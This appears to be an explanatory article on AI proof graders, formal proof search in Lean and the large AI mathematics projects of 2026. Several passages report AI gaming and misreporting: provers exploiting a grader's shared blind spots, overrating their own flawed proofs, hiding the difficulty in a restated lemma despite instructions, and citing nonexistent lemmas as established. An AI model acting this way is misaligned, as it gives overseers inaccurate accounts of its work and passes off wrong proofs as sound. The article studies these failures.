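A team of thirty mathematicians can't grade the millions of attempts that an AI system makes during training. Companies first got around this by using problems with numerical answers, which a program can check. But a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and proof problems often have no numerical answer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to grade whole proofs instead.

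Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model attempt them, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The researchers then trained a grader by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. For each proof, the grader had to list the faults it found and give a score. If the expert's score was s and the grader's was s′, the reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, so matching scores earned 1 and scores that differed by 1 earned 0.

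Under this reward, a grader that gives a bad proof a score of 0 earns full marks even if the faults it lists are imaginary. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by this model's verdict. The average quality of the grader's reports, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before.

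Next they trained a prover, with the grader's score as its reward. The prover also had to assess its own proof. The proof counted for 76 per cent of the reward and the self-assessment for 24 per cent. If the proof is worthless, a prover that rates it perfect gets 0, while one that identifies its errors can get 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the grader needed new examples. Expert labels were slow to produce, so Shao and colleagues automated them:

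1. The grader examines each new proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, the model checks several times whether the fault is real, and a majority decides.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survive, the proof gets that score.
4. If no examination turns up a genuine fault, the proof gets a 1. Anything in between goes to a human expert or is thrown away.

This procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training. It relies on the fact that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, as in the X² + 7 example.

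For hard problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It revises the best ones in response to the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks. Human experts judged that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. These expert grades are better evidence than some of the paper's other comparisons, in which DeepSeek used its own grader to score a prover trained to get high scores from it.

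### Using Lean to check single steps

Wang and colleagues measured how well more recent models grade proofs. They had GPT-4o write proofs for 350 Olympiad-style problems and 200 university-level ones, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each. GPT-5.4 was the best of six models at locating that error. When it simply read the proofs, it recognized nearly all the wrong ones but also rejected many correct ones.

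Their system, FaithSieve, adds Lean to this reading. Translating a whole proof would defeat the purpose, because a strong prover can reach the conclusion by a route that avoids the mistake. If a proof goes from a to b and from b to c, a Lean proof that a implies c does not show that either step is sound. FaithSieve therefore splits the proof into small steps and records the assumptions and goal at each one. A model then rates how suspicious each step looks. The system starts with the earliest suspicious step and a few before it, and translates what each must prove into a Lean statement.

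Another model then compares the Lean statement with the prose. If they match closely enough, the system tries to prove the statement, or to disprove it if the step looks wrong. A failure to do either counts as inconclusive. In one example, a proof had derived two equations and concluded that a = 4/3:

```
12a − 2b = 20
 9a +  b = 14
```

Lean confirmed that a is not 4/3. Wang and colleagues made their own mistake in explaining the example. They wrote that adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 24, so a = 4/5, but the sum is 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. This doesn't affect the Lean proof, which shows only that a differs from 4/3, but the proof didn't check the explanation printed beneath it.

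These are the results with GPT-5.4:

| Proofs | Method | Right proofs rejected | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad | GPT-5.4 alone | 33 of 153 (21.6%) | 8 of 197 (4.1%) |
| Olympiad | FaithSieve | 14 of 153 (9.2%) | 8 of 197 (4.1%) |
| University | GPT-5.4 alone | 22 of 130 (16.9%) | 4 of 70 (5.7%) |
| University | FaithSieve | 9 of 130 (6.9%) | 6 of 70 (8.6%) |

FaithSieve more than halved the number of correct proofs that GPT-5.4 rejected, presumably because Lean could prove steps that had only looked suspicious. It did not catch more of the incorrect proofs, and it used about 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a single reading.

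FaithSieve's weak point is its comparison of Lean with prose. Experts judged 20 of 135 Lean statements unfaithful, and FaithSieve had accepted 13 of those. Without the comparison, though, it was worse at locating errors than GPT-5.4 was without Lean. Error rates in late 2026 could be higher or lower. OpenAI has released stronger graders since GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer provers probably make subtler mistakes.

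### Why most accepted proofs can be wrong

Whether an error rate of 5 per cent is tolerable depends on how many of the submitted proofs are right. Suppose a grader judges both right and wrong proofs correctly 95 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of the proofs it receives are right. Out of 10,000 proofs, 100 are right, and the grader accepts 95 of them. It also accepts 5 per cent of the 9,900 wrong ones, which is 495. Only 95 of the 590 accepted proofs, or about 16 per cent, are right.

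If half of the submissions had been right, 95 per cent of the accepted ones would have been right. This is why a grader can score well on a benchmark but do poorly on open problems, where fewer submissions are right. In the Olympiad test, GPT-5.4 alone accepted 128 proofs, of which 120 were right. If only 1 per cent of the submitted proofs had been right, the same error rates would have reduced the share of accepted proofs that were right from 94 per cent to 16 per cent.

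An obvious remedy is to grade each proof several times and accept it only if every grading is favourable. This works very well if the errors are independent, meaning that one grader's mistake on a proof makes another's no more likely. Now suppose instead that 2 per cent of the wrong proofs contain an error that every grader overlooks, and that the graders' other mistakes are independent. Each grader still accepts 5 per cent of wrong proofs overall, but the result is very different:

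| Favourable gradings required | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted, independent errors | Share right | Wrong proofs accepted, some shared errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 495 | 16% | 495 | 16% |
| 2 | 90 | 25 | 78% | 207 | 30% |
| 3 | 86 | 1 | 99% | 198 | 30% |

When graders share errors, the third grading barely helps. Adding graders does not remove the 198 wrong proofs that they all accept, so even if they also accepted all 100 correct proofs, only about a third of the accepted proofs would be correct.

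Each extra grading also rejects a few more correct proofs. If a grader had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a correct proof at each reading, independently of the other readings, fewer than 4 in 100 correct proofs would pass 64 readings in a row. DeepSeek's rule is usable only because its grader objects to finished proofs much less often than that, and because the prover keeps rewriting until the objections stop.

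Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that shared errors are common when the same model does all the grading. GPT-5.4's accuracy at telling correct university proofs from incorrect ones fell from 87 per cent with one vote to 85.5 per cent with five. They also had Qwen3.5-9B judge 200 pieces of step-by-step reasoning up to 241 times each. Its accuracy at locating the first error was 51.6 per cent with one vote and 51.0 per cent with all 241, and in 90 of the 200 cases every vote was the same. The Qwen test is an extreme case, since the model was small, had its extended reasoning switched off, and was judging puzzles about arithmetic, brackets and shuffled objects.

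Using different models to check a proof should help, but they can share blind spots. Liu reports that Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, found no error in a number theory draft over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tests them, then found an error while running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu describes OSVerify as one of his own group's systems and chose the example, so it doesn't establish how often this happens, but it suggests that changing the instructions can matter more than adding reviewers.

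### What a prover learns from a grader's mistakes

Shared errors do more damage when the grader's verdict is also the prover's reward. If a grader made random mistakes in one reading out of 20, it would reward wrong proofs 5% of the time and right proofs 95% of the time, so training would favour right proofs. But a wrong proof whose error the grader always misses is rewarded as often as a right one, so training makes both more common.

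Suppose the grader would always accept the 590 accepted proofs in the example, and that training continued until the prover produced only proofs like them. The prover's score would rise from about 6 per cent to 100, because the grader would approve every proof, but about 84 per cent of the proofs would still be wrong. In practice the outcome could be worse, because a vague sentence at the difficult point is usually easier to produce than the missing argument.

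Shao and colleagues saw a mild form of this. When they asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Rewarding accurate self-assessment addresses that problem, and retraining the grader on the prover's latest work should help it catch some of the errors it misses. But the automatic labels come from the grader. If it misses an error in every check, the proof gets a 1 and goes back into training as an example of a good proof. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements, which is reassuring for competition problems. For research problems, experts would have to keep checking samples, and they can miss some of the same errors as the model.

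### The three withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one of them. The other two used a construction that depended on that argument. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a topic in algebraic geometry related to the Hodge conjecture.

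OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn paper. Its announcement, as summarized in 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), describes what the error invalidated but does not identify who found it. A spokesperson told reporters that the company welcomes mathematicians' scrutiny, corrects errors promptly, and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

None of the three papers had Lean code. A complete Lean proof of the main theorem could not have relied on the invalid argument, so trying to write one would probably have exposed the problem. However, the episode is weak evidence for the value of Lean. A single error caused all three papers to fail, and because more than half of the release lacked Lean code, that error was more likely than not to fall in a paper without it.

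Most of the errors found were less serious. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and update a citation. More errors have turned up since. Liu reports that in one test OSVerify, this time running on GPT-6 Astra, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI manuscripts it checked, and that OpenAI's own model had overlooked them.

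## How machines search for proofs

Kernels and graders can only check a proof once somebody has found one. If a proof takes 30 steps and 20 moves look plausible at each step, there are 20^30, or about 10^39, paths to try. A computer that tried a billion paths a second would need about 3 × 10^22 years. If good guidance cut the choice to an average of 1.5 moves per step, there would be only 1.5^30, or about 190,000, paths, and the same computer could try them all in about a fifth of a millisecond. Real searches are slower because Lean has to run every step, but 190,000 paths would still be manageable.

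Most of the work of finding a proof is deciding which possible steps to ignore. Worst-case limits on proof search prevent any method from doing this well for every statement, but a method only has to work for the statements people want to prove.

### Tree search with a learned guide

In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-f showed that a language model could suggest steps for formal proofs. Google DeepMind later built AlphaProof by combining such suggestions with the search method of AlphaZero, its program for chess and Go. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof in detail.

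AlphaProof builds a Lean proof one tactic at a time. At each point, the state consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove. In the proof about even numbers, the state after the two `obtain` lines contains the facts a = s + s and b = t + t, and the goal that a + b is even. A neural network takes the state as input and produces two outputs. The policy is a list of tactics to try, which in this case should include `use s + t`. The value is an estimate of how many more tactics the proof needs.

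The search goes like this:

1. Start from the theorem and follow the highest-scoring tactic at each state, until reaching a state that the search has not yet explored.
2. Take six tactics from the policy and run each one in Lean. Discard any that produce errors, and merge any that lead to the same state.
3. Estimate the value of the new state, and use it to update the scores of the tactics that led there.
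4. Stop if the proof is complete or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 1.

The score of a tactic a is:

```
score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)
```

Q(a) is high when the end of the proof seems near. If about m steps seem to remain, it is 0.99^(m−1), which is 0.91 for 10 steps and 0.61 for 50. The rest of the formula makes the search return to tactics it has tried less often. N is the number of choices the search has made at this state, and n(a) is the number of times it chose a, so a tactic's score rises whenever the search picks a different one. P(a) reflects the policy's confidence in a, and c sets how much the rest of the formula counts relative to Q(a).

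In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, P(a) is the policy's probability raised to the power 1/200. This turns 0.5 into 0.997 and 0.001 into 0.966, so the policy barely affects the order in which the search tries the six tactics. The policy mainly helps by putting a useful tactic among the six. If none of them is useful, the search needs a second batch of six, which with these settings comes only after about 2,150 visits to the state.

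Some tactics split a goal into several goals that all need proofs. AlphaProof then tends to work on the one that looks hardest, since proving the easy ones doesn't help if the hard one remains unproved. It also counts only the longest branch when it estimates the remaining steps. A split into two 10-step goals counts as 10 steps, while a split into goals of 2 and 18 steps counts as 18, so the search favors splits that divide the difficulty evenly.

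### Learning from the kernel's verdict

The network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from 300,000 steps in Mathlib's proofs. For the main stage of training, DeepMind needed far more problems than people had ever written in Lean. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million prose problems into some 80 million formal statements, with many versions of each problem. Training then repeated this loop:

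```
choose a statement, and decide at random whether to prove or disprove it
run the tree search with the current network
if Lean accepts the result:
    add its states and tactics to the training data
train the network to predict those tactics and the number of steps left
```

Many of the translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated problem, and Lean checks the result just as reliably. A model grader, by contrast, can repeatedly reward the same bad argument.

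The translation took the equivalent of about 100,000 days of computing on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, and the main training took another 80,000. This preparation greatly reduced the computing needed for each search. The finished network solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with vastly more rounds.

### When almost every attempt fails

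This kind of training requires some successful attempts. Suppose that a network picks the right tactic half the time and that a proof takes 30 tactics. The network will succeed about once in a billion attempts, and an attempt that fails at the last step gets the same reward as one that fails at the first. Researchers call this a sparse reward because the training signal shows only whether the whole attempt succeeded.

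Counting the gaps left in an unfinished proof doesn't work as a way to give partial credit. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) examined failed attempts by a later DeepMind system and found that it often moved the whole difficulty into a single unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Such a file has only one gap, but it is no closer to a proof. The system continued to do this even when told not to.

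Splitting the proof into good lemmas can greatly shorten the search, but somebody has to think of the lemmas first. In the example, three lemmas of ten steps each would take about 1,000 attempts apiece, or 3,000 in total instead of a billion.

Another remedy is a curriculum, which concentrates training on problems of the right difficulty. AlphaProof gave full weight to new problems and to those it solved only some of the time. It gave a tenth of that weight to problems it kept failing, and a thousandth to problems it had proved twelve times in a row.

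The learned value estimate helps within a single search because it gives a signal after every tactic. But Hubert and colleagues discarded failed searches, so the network learned distances only from states that had led to a proof or disproof. Its estimates may well be too optimistic for dead ends.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained on variants of the target. Gemini generated hundreds of thousands of related statements, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas, and a copy of the network then trained on these and the target together. Even if the target was out of reach at first, some of the variants were not, so the copy had successes to learn from. The table gives the share of problems solved, with average computing time per problem on one TPU:

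| Computing time | Method | Past olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | Search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computing as the first, and solves about twice as many Putnam problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved, and spent two to three days on each. It did not solve the other two, which were both in combinatorics. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

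### Writing a whole proof and repairing it

A general-purpose language model can write an entire Lean file at once instead of choosing tactics one by one. Hubert and colleagues credit a 2023 system named Baldur with pioneering this approach. The first version usually fails, but Lean reports where and why, and the model can use the report to revise it:

```
write a first version of the Lean file
repeat until Lean accepts a complete proof or the money runs out:
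    edit the file
    compile it, and read the errors and remaining goals
    from time to time, write notes on what worked and what failed,
        and continue from the notes in a fresh conversation
```

Repair needs a model that can understand the errors. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 of the easier problems in a new olympiad benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20 per cent of them when it wrote 128 separate proofs for each, and 36.6 per cent when it wrote one and revised it up to 20 times. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model trained specially for Lean, did worse with revision, solving 6.6 per cent rather than 10 per cent. Presumably it had learned to write Lean but not to revise a proof in response to error messages.

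The design of the loop also matters. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, compared their loop, h1, with the earlier AxProverBase on 100 Putnam problems. Both used Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of $20 per problem. h1 solved 69 problems and AxProverBase solved 18. AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each error report, while h1 makes small edits and compiles after each one. In AxProverBase, 42 per cent of failed compilations stopped because of an incorrect attempt to load a library file, which cannot happen in h1. Without tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of code, h1 solved only 49 problems.

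A loop like this can run for a long time. Across Moalla and colleagues' experiments, successful attempts took up to 95 hours and produced proofs of up to 7,124 lines. On open problems, telling the model not to give up merely because a problem was open also helped. A single attempt with detailed instructions that included this one did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

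LEAP, the system that Kung and colleagues built at Google, adds a plan to the loop. It treats the theorem as its first goal and handles every goal in the same way:

1. Write a prose proof of the goal, translate it into Lean and repair the errors. If this succeeds, the goal is done.
2. Otherwise, propose some lemmas and write a Lean proof of the goal that relies on them. The lemmas may have `sorry` in place of a proof, but nothing else may.
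3. Ask a language model whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal. If they aren't, propose different ones.
4. Add the lemmas to the list of goals.

Because Lean checks the proof in step 2, proving all the lemmas is guaranteed to prove the goal. A goal can have several plans, and only one has to succeed. If two plans use the same lemma, LEAP proves it once and keeps the result even if it abandons one of the plans. A version of LEAP without this sharing solved 34 of the benchmark's 60 problems, compared with 42 for the full system.

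Lean cannot carry out step 3, since it has no measure of whether a lemma is easier than the theorem. When Kung and colleagues removed that step, LEAP failed in all eight runs on a Putnam problem about counting permutations, whereas the full version had needed two runs to solve it. LEAP restated a claim by unfolding the definitions, then proposed a lemma that folded them back up, restoring the original claim. Lean accepted each move, so the system repeated the cycle until its budget ran out. This is only one problem, but the behaviour resembles what Tsoukalas and colleagues saw in their failed proofs.

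For the main test, Lean experts wrote formal statements of 60 olympiad-style problems, half of them harder than the rest. LEAP used Gemini 3.1 Pro, received only the formal statements, and had two attempts at each problem.

| System | Easier 30 | Harder 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 attempts | 3 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, 128 attempts | 6 | 1 | 7 (12%) |
| Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic | 23 | 6 | 29 (48%) |
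| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 | 13 | 36 (60%) |
| LEAP | 25 | 17 | 42 (70%) |

Kung and colleagues describe this as a rise from under 10 per cent to 70 per cent. The lower figure is accurate for a single attempt by Gemini, which succeeded about 2.4 per cent of the time, but Gemini reached 12 per cent with 128 attempts. Of the 18 problems that LEAP failed to solve, 12 were in geometry, which is awkward to express in Lean, and six were in combinatorics.

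LEAP also proved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, using 822 minutes of total running time and about 28 million tokens. Gemini alone had solved none of them in 128 attempts each. Moalla and colleagues later solved all 12 with the same model in their much simpler loop, for about $7 a problem, so these problems did not require LEAP's planning. Gemini alone had failed on them because it had no chance to revise its work. The harder olympiad problems are better evidence for LEAP's lemma graph, because Kung and colleagues compared versions of the same system on them.

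### How much repeated attempts help

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of producing a proof, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one proof, and 300 give 95 per cent. Repeated attempts are useful only if the search can identify a successful one. With Lean, a program can check each attempt and stop at the first proof that passes. A search that relied on a model grader might stop at a wrong proof.

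Checking a proof also takes much less time than writing one. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that proves Lean statements on request. The language model accounts for 86 per cent of the service's running time and Lean for 9 per cent.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average success rate can make repetition look far more promising than it is. On the easier half of Kung and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini's attempts succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time. If that had been the chance on every problem, 128 attempts at each would have solved almost all 30, but they solved only six. The success rate on those six averaged 23 per cent, so a handful of attempts would often have been enough. On the other 24, all 128 attempts failed. Repetition helps when a model fails through bad luck, but a model with no realistic chance of finding the idea has to learn something between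 attempts.

### Nine Erdős problems and 44 conjectures about sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried these methods on unsolved problems. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, comes in several versions. The basic agent runs separate copies of the repair loop with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The full agent can also send gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, and it keeps a shared collection of unfinished proofs. Since Lean doesn't score partial progress, a cheaper Gemini model ranks these proofs, seven at a time, by how clear, plausible and original they look. The system converts the rankings into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players, and mostly builds on the highest-rated proofs.

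These ratings are opinions, so they can be wrong. The failed proofs that hid the difficulty in a single lemma were among the highest rated on their respective problems.

The researchers ran the full agent on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the problems in the catalogue that had formal statements in DeepMind's collection at the time. The agent solved nine, or 2.5 per cent. Two of the nine dated from 1970 and asked for fairly dense infinite sets of whole numbers in which no member divides the sum of two larger members.

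They also had Gemini formalize 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the sequence's correct opening terms. The agent found 44 proofs that passed a manual check for accurate statements and novelty.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. This figure excludes the money spent on the 344 failures, so it understates the cost of finding a solvable problem.

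The researchers then ran the simpler agents on the nine solved problems and were surprised that the basic agent solved all of them. It cost two to five times as much as the full agent on the two hardest problems, but less on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof's quick search alone nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any. The strength of the language model evidently mattered more than the system built around it. The comparison covers only problems that the full agent had already solved, so it doesn't show how many of the other 344 the basic agent might have solved.

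Later work also favours simple agents. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with the same Gemini model on five of the Erdős problems. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, at $121 per success, compared with 76 per cent at $317 for DeepMind's full agent. One long h1 attempt also cost less than three shorter ones for the same success rate, presumably because a long attempt can build on its own notes. On a sixth problem the full agent did better, since all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out.

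In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave the 492 sequence conjectures to general models with a few basic tools. The best settled 147 of them, with a limit of $50 per attempt. More elaborate loops did not improve the results on a random sample of 100, and neither did access to 476,000 research papers. The increase from DeepMind's 44 to 147 exaggerates the progress, because DeepMind's results had passed a manual check, whereas Adamczewski used the formal statements as they were. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* notes that some of these statements may not match the original conjectures.

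### Verifier's law

All these systems depend on reliable checking that takes little compute. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed as a general rule that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Wei predicted that AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify".

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the checks contain little noise, and solutions are easy to rank by quality. Formal proofs mostly have the first four but not the last, since Lean does not rank failed proofs. Wei answers that one can average pass-or-fail results over many examples. This works for training on 80 million problems, but a million failed attempts at a single open problem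 average to zero, which gives no way to rank them.

Results on competition problems support the rule. In 2025, AlphaProof needed 500 days of computing per problem to prove 56 per cent of a set of Putnam problems. A year later, Eureka proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, the full collection, using a freely available model with no special training for the task.

But ease of checking cannot be the whole explanation, because success rates vary enormously among tasks that all use Lean:

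| Task | Solved | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 670 of 672 (99.7%) | Moalla and colleagues |
| Advanced algebra problems | 90 of 100 | Moalla and colleagues |
| Research conjectures with known proofs | 78 of 100 | Moalla and colleagues |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | 147 of 492 (30%) | Adamczewski |
| Assorted open conjectures | 8 of 236 (3.4%) | Moalla and colleagues |

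The models and budgets differ somewhat from row to row, but not by enough to account for this range. The rows differ most in how hard the mathematics is and how much of it people have already worked out.

Better models make a difference on open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 conjectures, with one attempt at each. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. An error in the assumed prices gave GPT-6 Astra an advantage by letting it spend up to $572 on an attempt instead of $300. The results date from September, and OpenAI released its 722 papers the following month, so scores like these soon go out of date.

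Wei's rule is hard to test as a forecast because it has no deadline for tasks in general, and because anyone can claim that a problem AI fails to solve was impossible to solve. Wei gives a rough date, "the next few years", for solvable problems with all five properties, but an open conjecture lacks the fifth. The rule is a good guide to where training will be effective, but it is much less useful for predicting which conjecture AI will prove next.

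### Searching in Lean or in prose

A system can look for a proof directly in Lean, or find one in prose and formalize it afterwards. Prose lets a model skip routine steps and use results that Mathlib lacks. Lean catches a mistake when it compiles the file, before anything else depends on it. Lean also exposes invented references. Some of the failed proofs that Tsoukalas and colleagues examined relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results but that did not exist. A busy referee might have accepted such a citation, but in Lean it remained a `sorry`.

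Searching in Lean can also reveal that a formal statement is wrong. h1 found a short disproof of a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem about three-dimensional shapes, because that version left out one of the assumptions.

Many systems now combine prose reasoning with formal proof. LEAP writes a prose argument before each piece of Lean. In Theo, a system by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, one agent writes a prose proof and another questions every doubtful step. Once no questions remain, the system splits the proof into lemmas and translates it into formal code. Theo proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, at about $5 each.

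A correct prose proof is not enough if the model translating it is weak. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini correct prose proofs of their 60 olympiad problems and asked it to translate each into Lean in one go. In 128 attempts per problem, it solved no more problems than it had without the proofs. They conclude that the difficulty was in writing Lean, not in the mathematics. The experiment supports the claim that writing Lean was difficult. But it is doubtful that the mathematics posed no difficulty in the harder problems, since the prose result they cite comes from an older Gemini model, which solved fewer than 18 per cent of those.

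Research papers are also hard to formalize because they are long. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, which took 258 lemmas and theorems in Lean. They found that in long runs an agent may change a definition and break proofs elsewhere, or gradually drift towards proving a different statement. Their system therefore gives agents small pieces to work on and checks each change before it takes effect. Aristotle, working as a single agent, failed on both papers after tens of hours.

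Aristotle had done better on a shorter argument in January 2026, when it turned GPT-5.2 Pro's informal solution to Erdős problem 728 into a Lean proof. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), this was the first Erdős problem recognized as solved by AI alone, with no earlier solution in the literature. The problem's original wording was vague, so people first had to settle what Erdős had meant.

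Formalizing a proof can involve finding part of it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a prose proof by ChatGPT that relied on a function never sending two inputs to the same output. The mathematicians had Aristotle formalize the proof in Lean, and later noticed that ChatGPT's function did not have this property, even though the Lean proof was complete. When they translated the Lean proof back into prose, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked, and they used the new function in their paper.

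## What the large AI mathematics projects of 2026 required

Four projects from the second half of 2026 show what it takes to use these methods at scale. The results OpenAI released in August and October were new, so its models had to find the proofs. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups started from arguments that mathematicians had already published, which AI agents translated into Lean. Translation also involves search, because published proofs leave out steps that Lean requires. But the published arguments gave the agents good evidence that each theorem was true and a rough outline of how to prove it.

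### New results from OpenAI

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the model's public release, as GPT-6 Astra, to early September. Each of the ten results settles or substantially advances a problem that had been open for at least ten years. One determines, in every dimension, how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates.

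According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each. OpenAI says its staff "helped" with the formalization but does not explain how. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean code contained no `sorry`, and concludes that every step is verified. However, checking for `sorry` would not detect any axioms the code added.

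OpenAI gives roughly $2,000 as the total price of the tokens "needed to find solutions to these problems", which averages about $200 for each of the ten problems. Scientific American also reports the figure as a total, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) understood OpenAI to have spent just under $2,000 on each problem. OpenAI calculated the total from the prices of a different model, Sol. The total does not seem to cover the manuscripts or the Lean proofs, and it may leave out failed attempts at the same problems.

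In October OpenAI tried a much larger set of problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an unreleased model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch, the resulting 722 manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 problems. That is 9.3 per cent of the problems, though "progress" can mean much less than a solution. This figure is not directly comparable with the 2.5 per cent of attempted Erdős problems that DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus had solved, because that figure counts only complete solutions with Lean proofs and the problems were different.

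The August price of $200 per solved problem might leave out the cost of failed attempts. If Astra solved 9.3 per cent of the problems it tried in August, as it did in October, and each failure cost as much as a success, the average cost per solved problem would have been about $2,150. Both assumptions are guesses, and failures could well cost more, since a model can stop once it has found a proof.

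By Xena's count, around 45 per cent of the October papers, or about 325, have "some Lean code". But the code states the paper's main result for only about 252 of the 290 theorems that came with it, so at most about 35 per cent of the papers have their main result stated in Lean. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written proofs on the whole release.

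### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to work on a Lean version, which they finished on 17 August. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account. The only Lean or mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents what to do first, with instructions such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

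The agents built on a lot of earlier work. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument, used Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from two earlier formalization projects, one of which Kevin Buzzard leads at Imperial College London.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, Anthropic reports, but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated one another's work. The run succeeded after the team moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had helped to build. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain, agents that edit shared files get in each other's way, and a change to one file can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it. Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs apart:

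1. An agent posts a statement without a proof, which the platform stores as a "card".
2. Other agents usually check whether the statement is true as written.
3. An agent proves the statement, either outright or with the help of other cards that may still lack proofs.
4. Once all of those cards have proofs, the platform marks the statement as proved, and does the same for any statement that was waiting only for this one.

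Step 2 caught mistakes that would have wasted a lot of time, since no agent could have proved a false card. About an hour and a half before the end, after another agent objected, an agent found that it had approved a false lemma. The lemma cancelled a multiplication by r, which assumes that two things are equal whenever r times one equals r times the other. This can fail, as on a 12-hour clock, where doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2.

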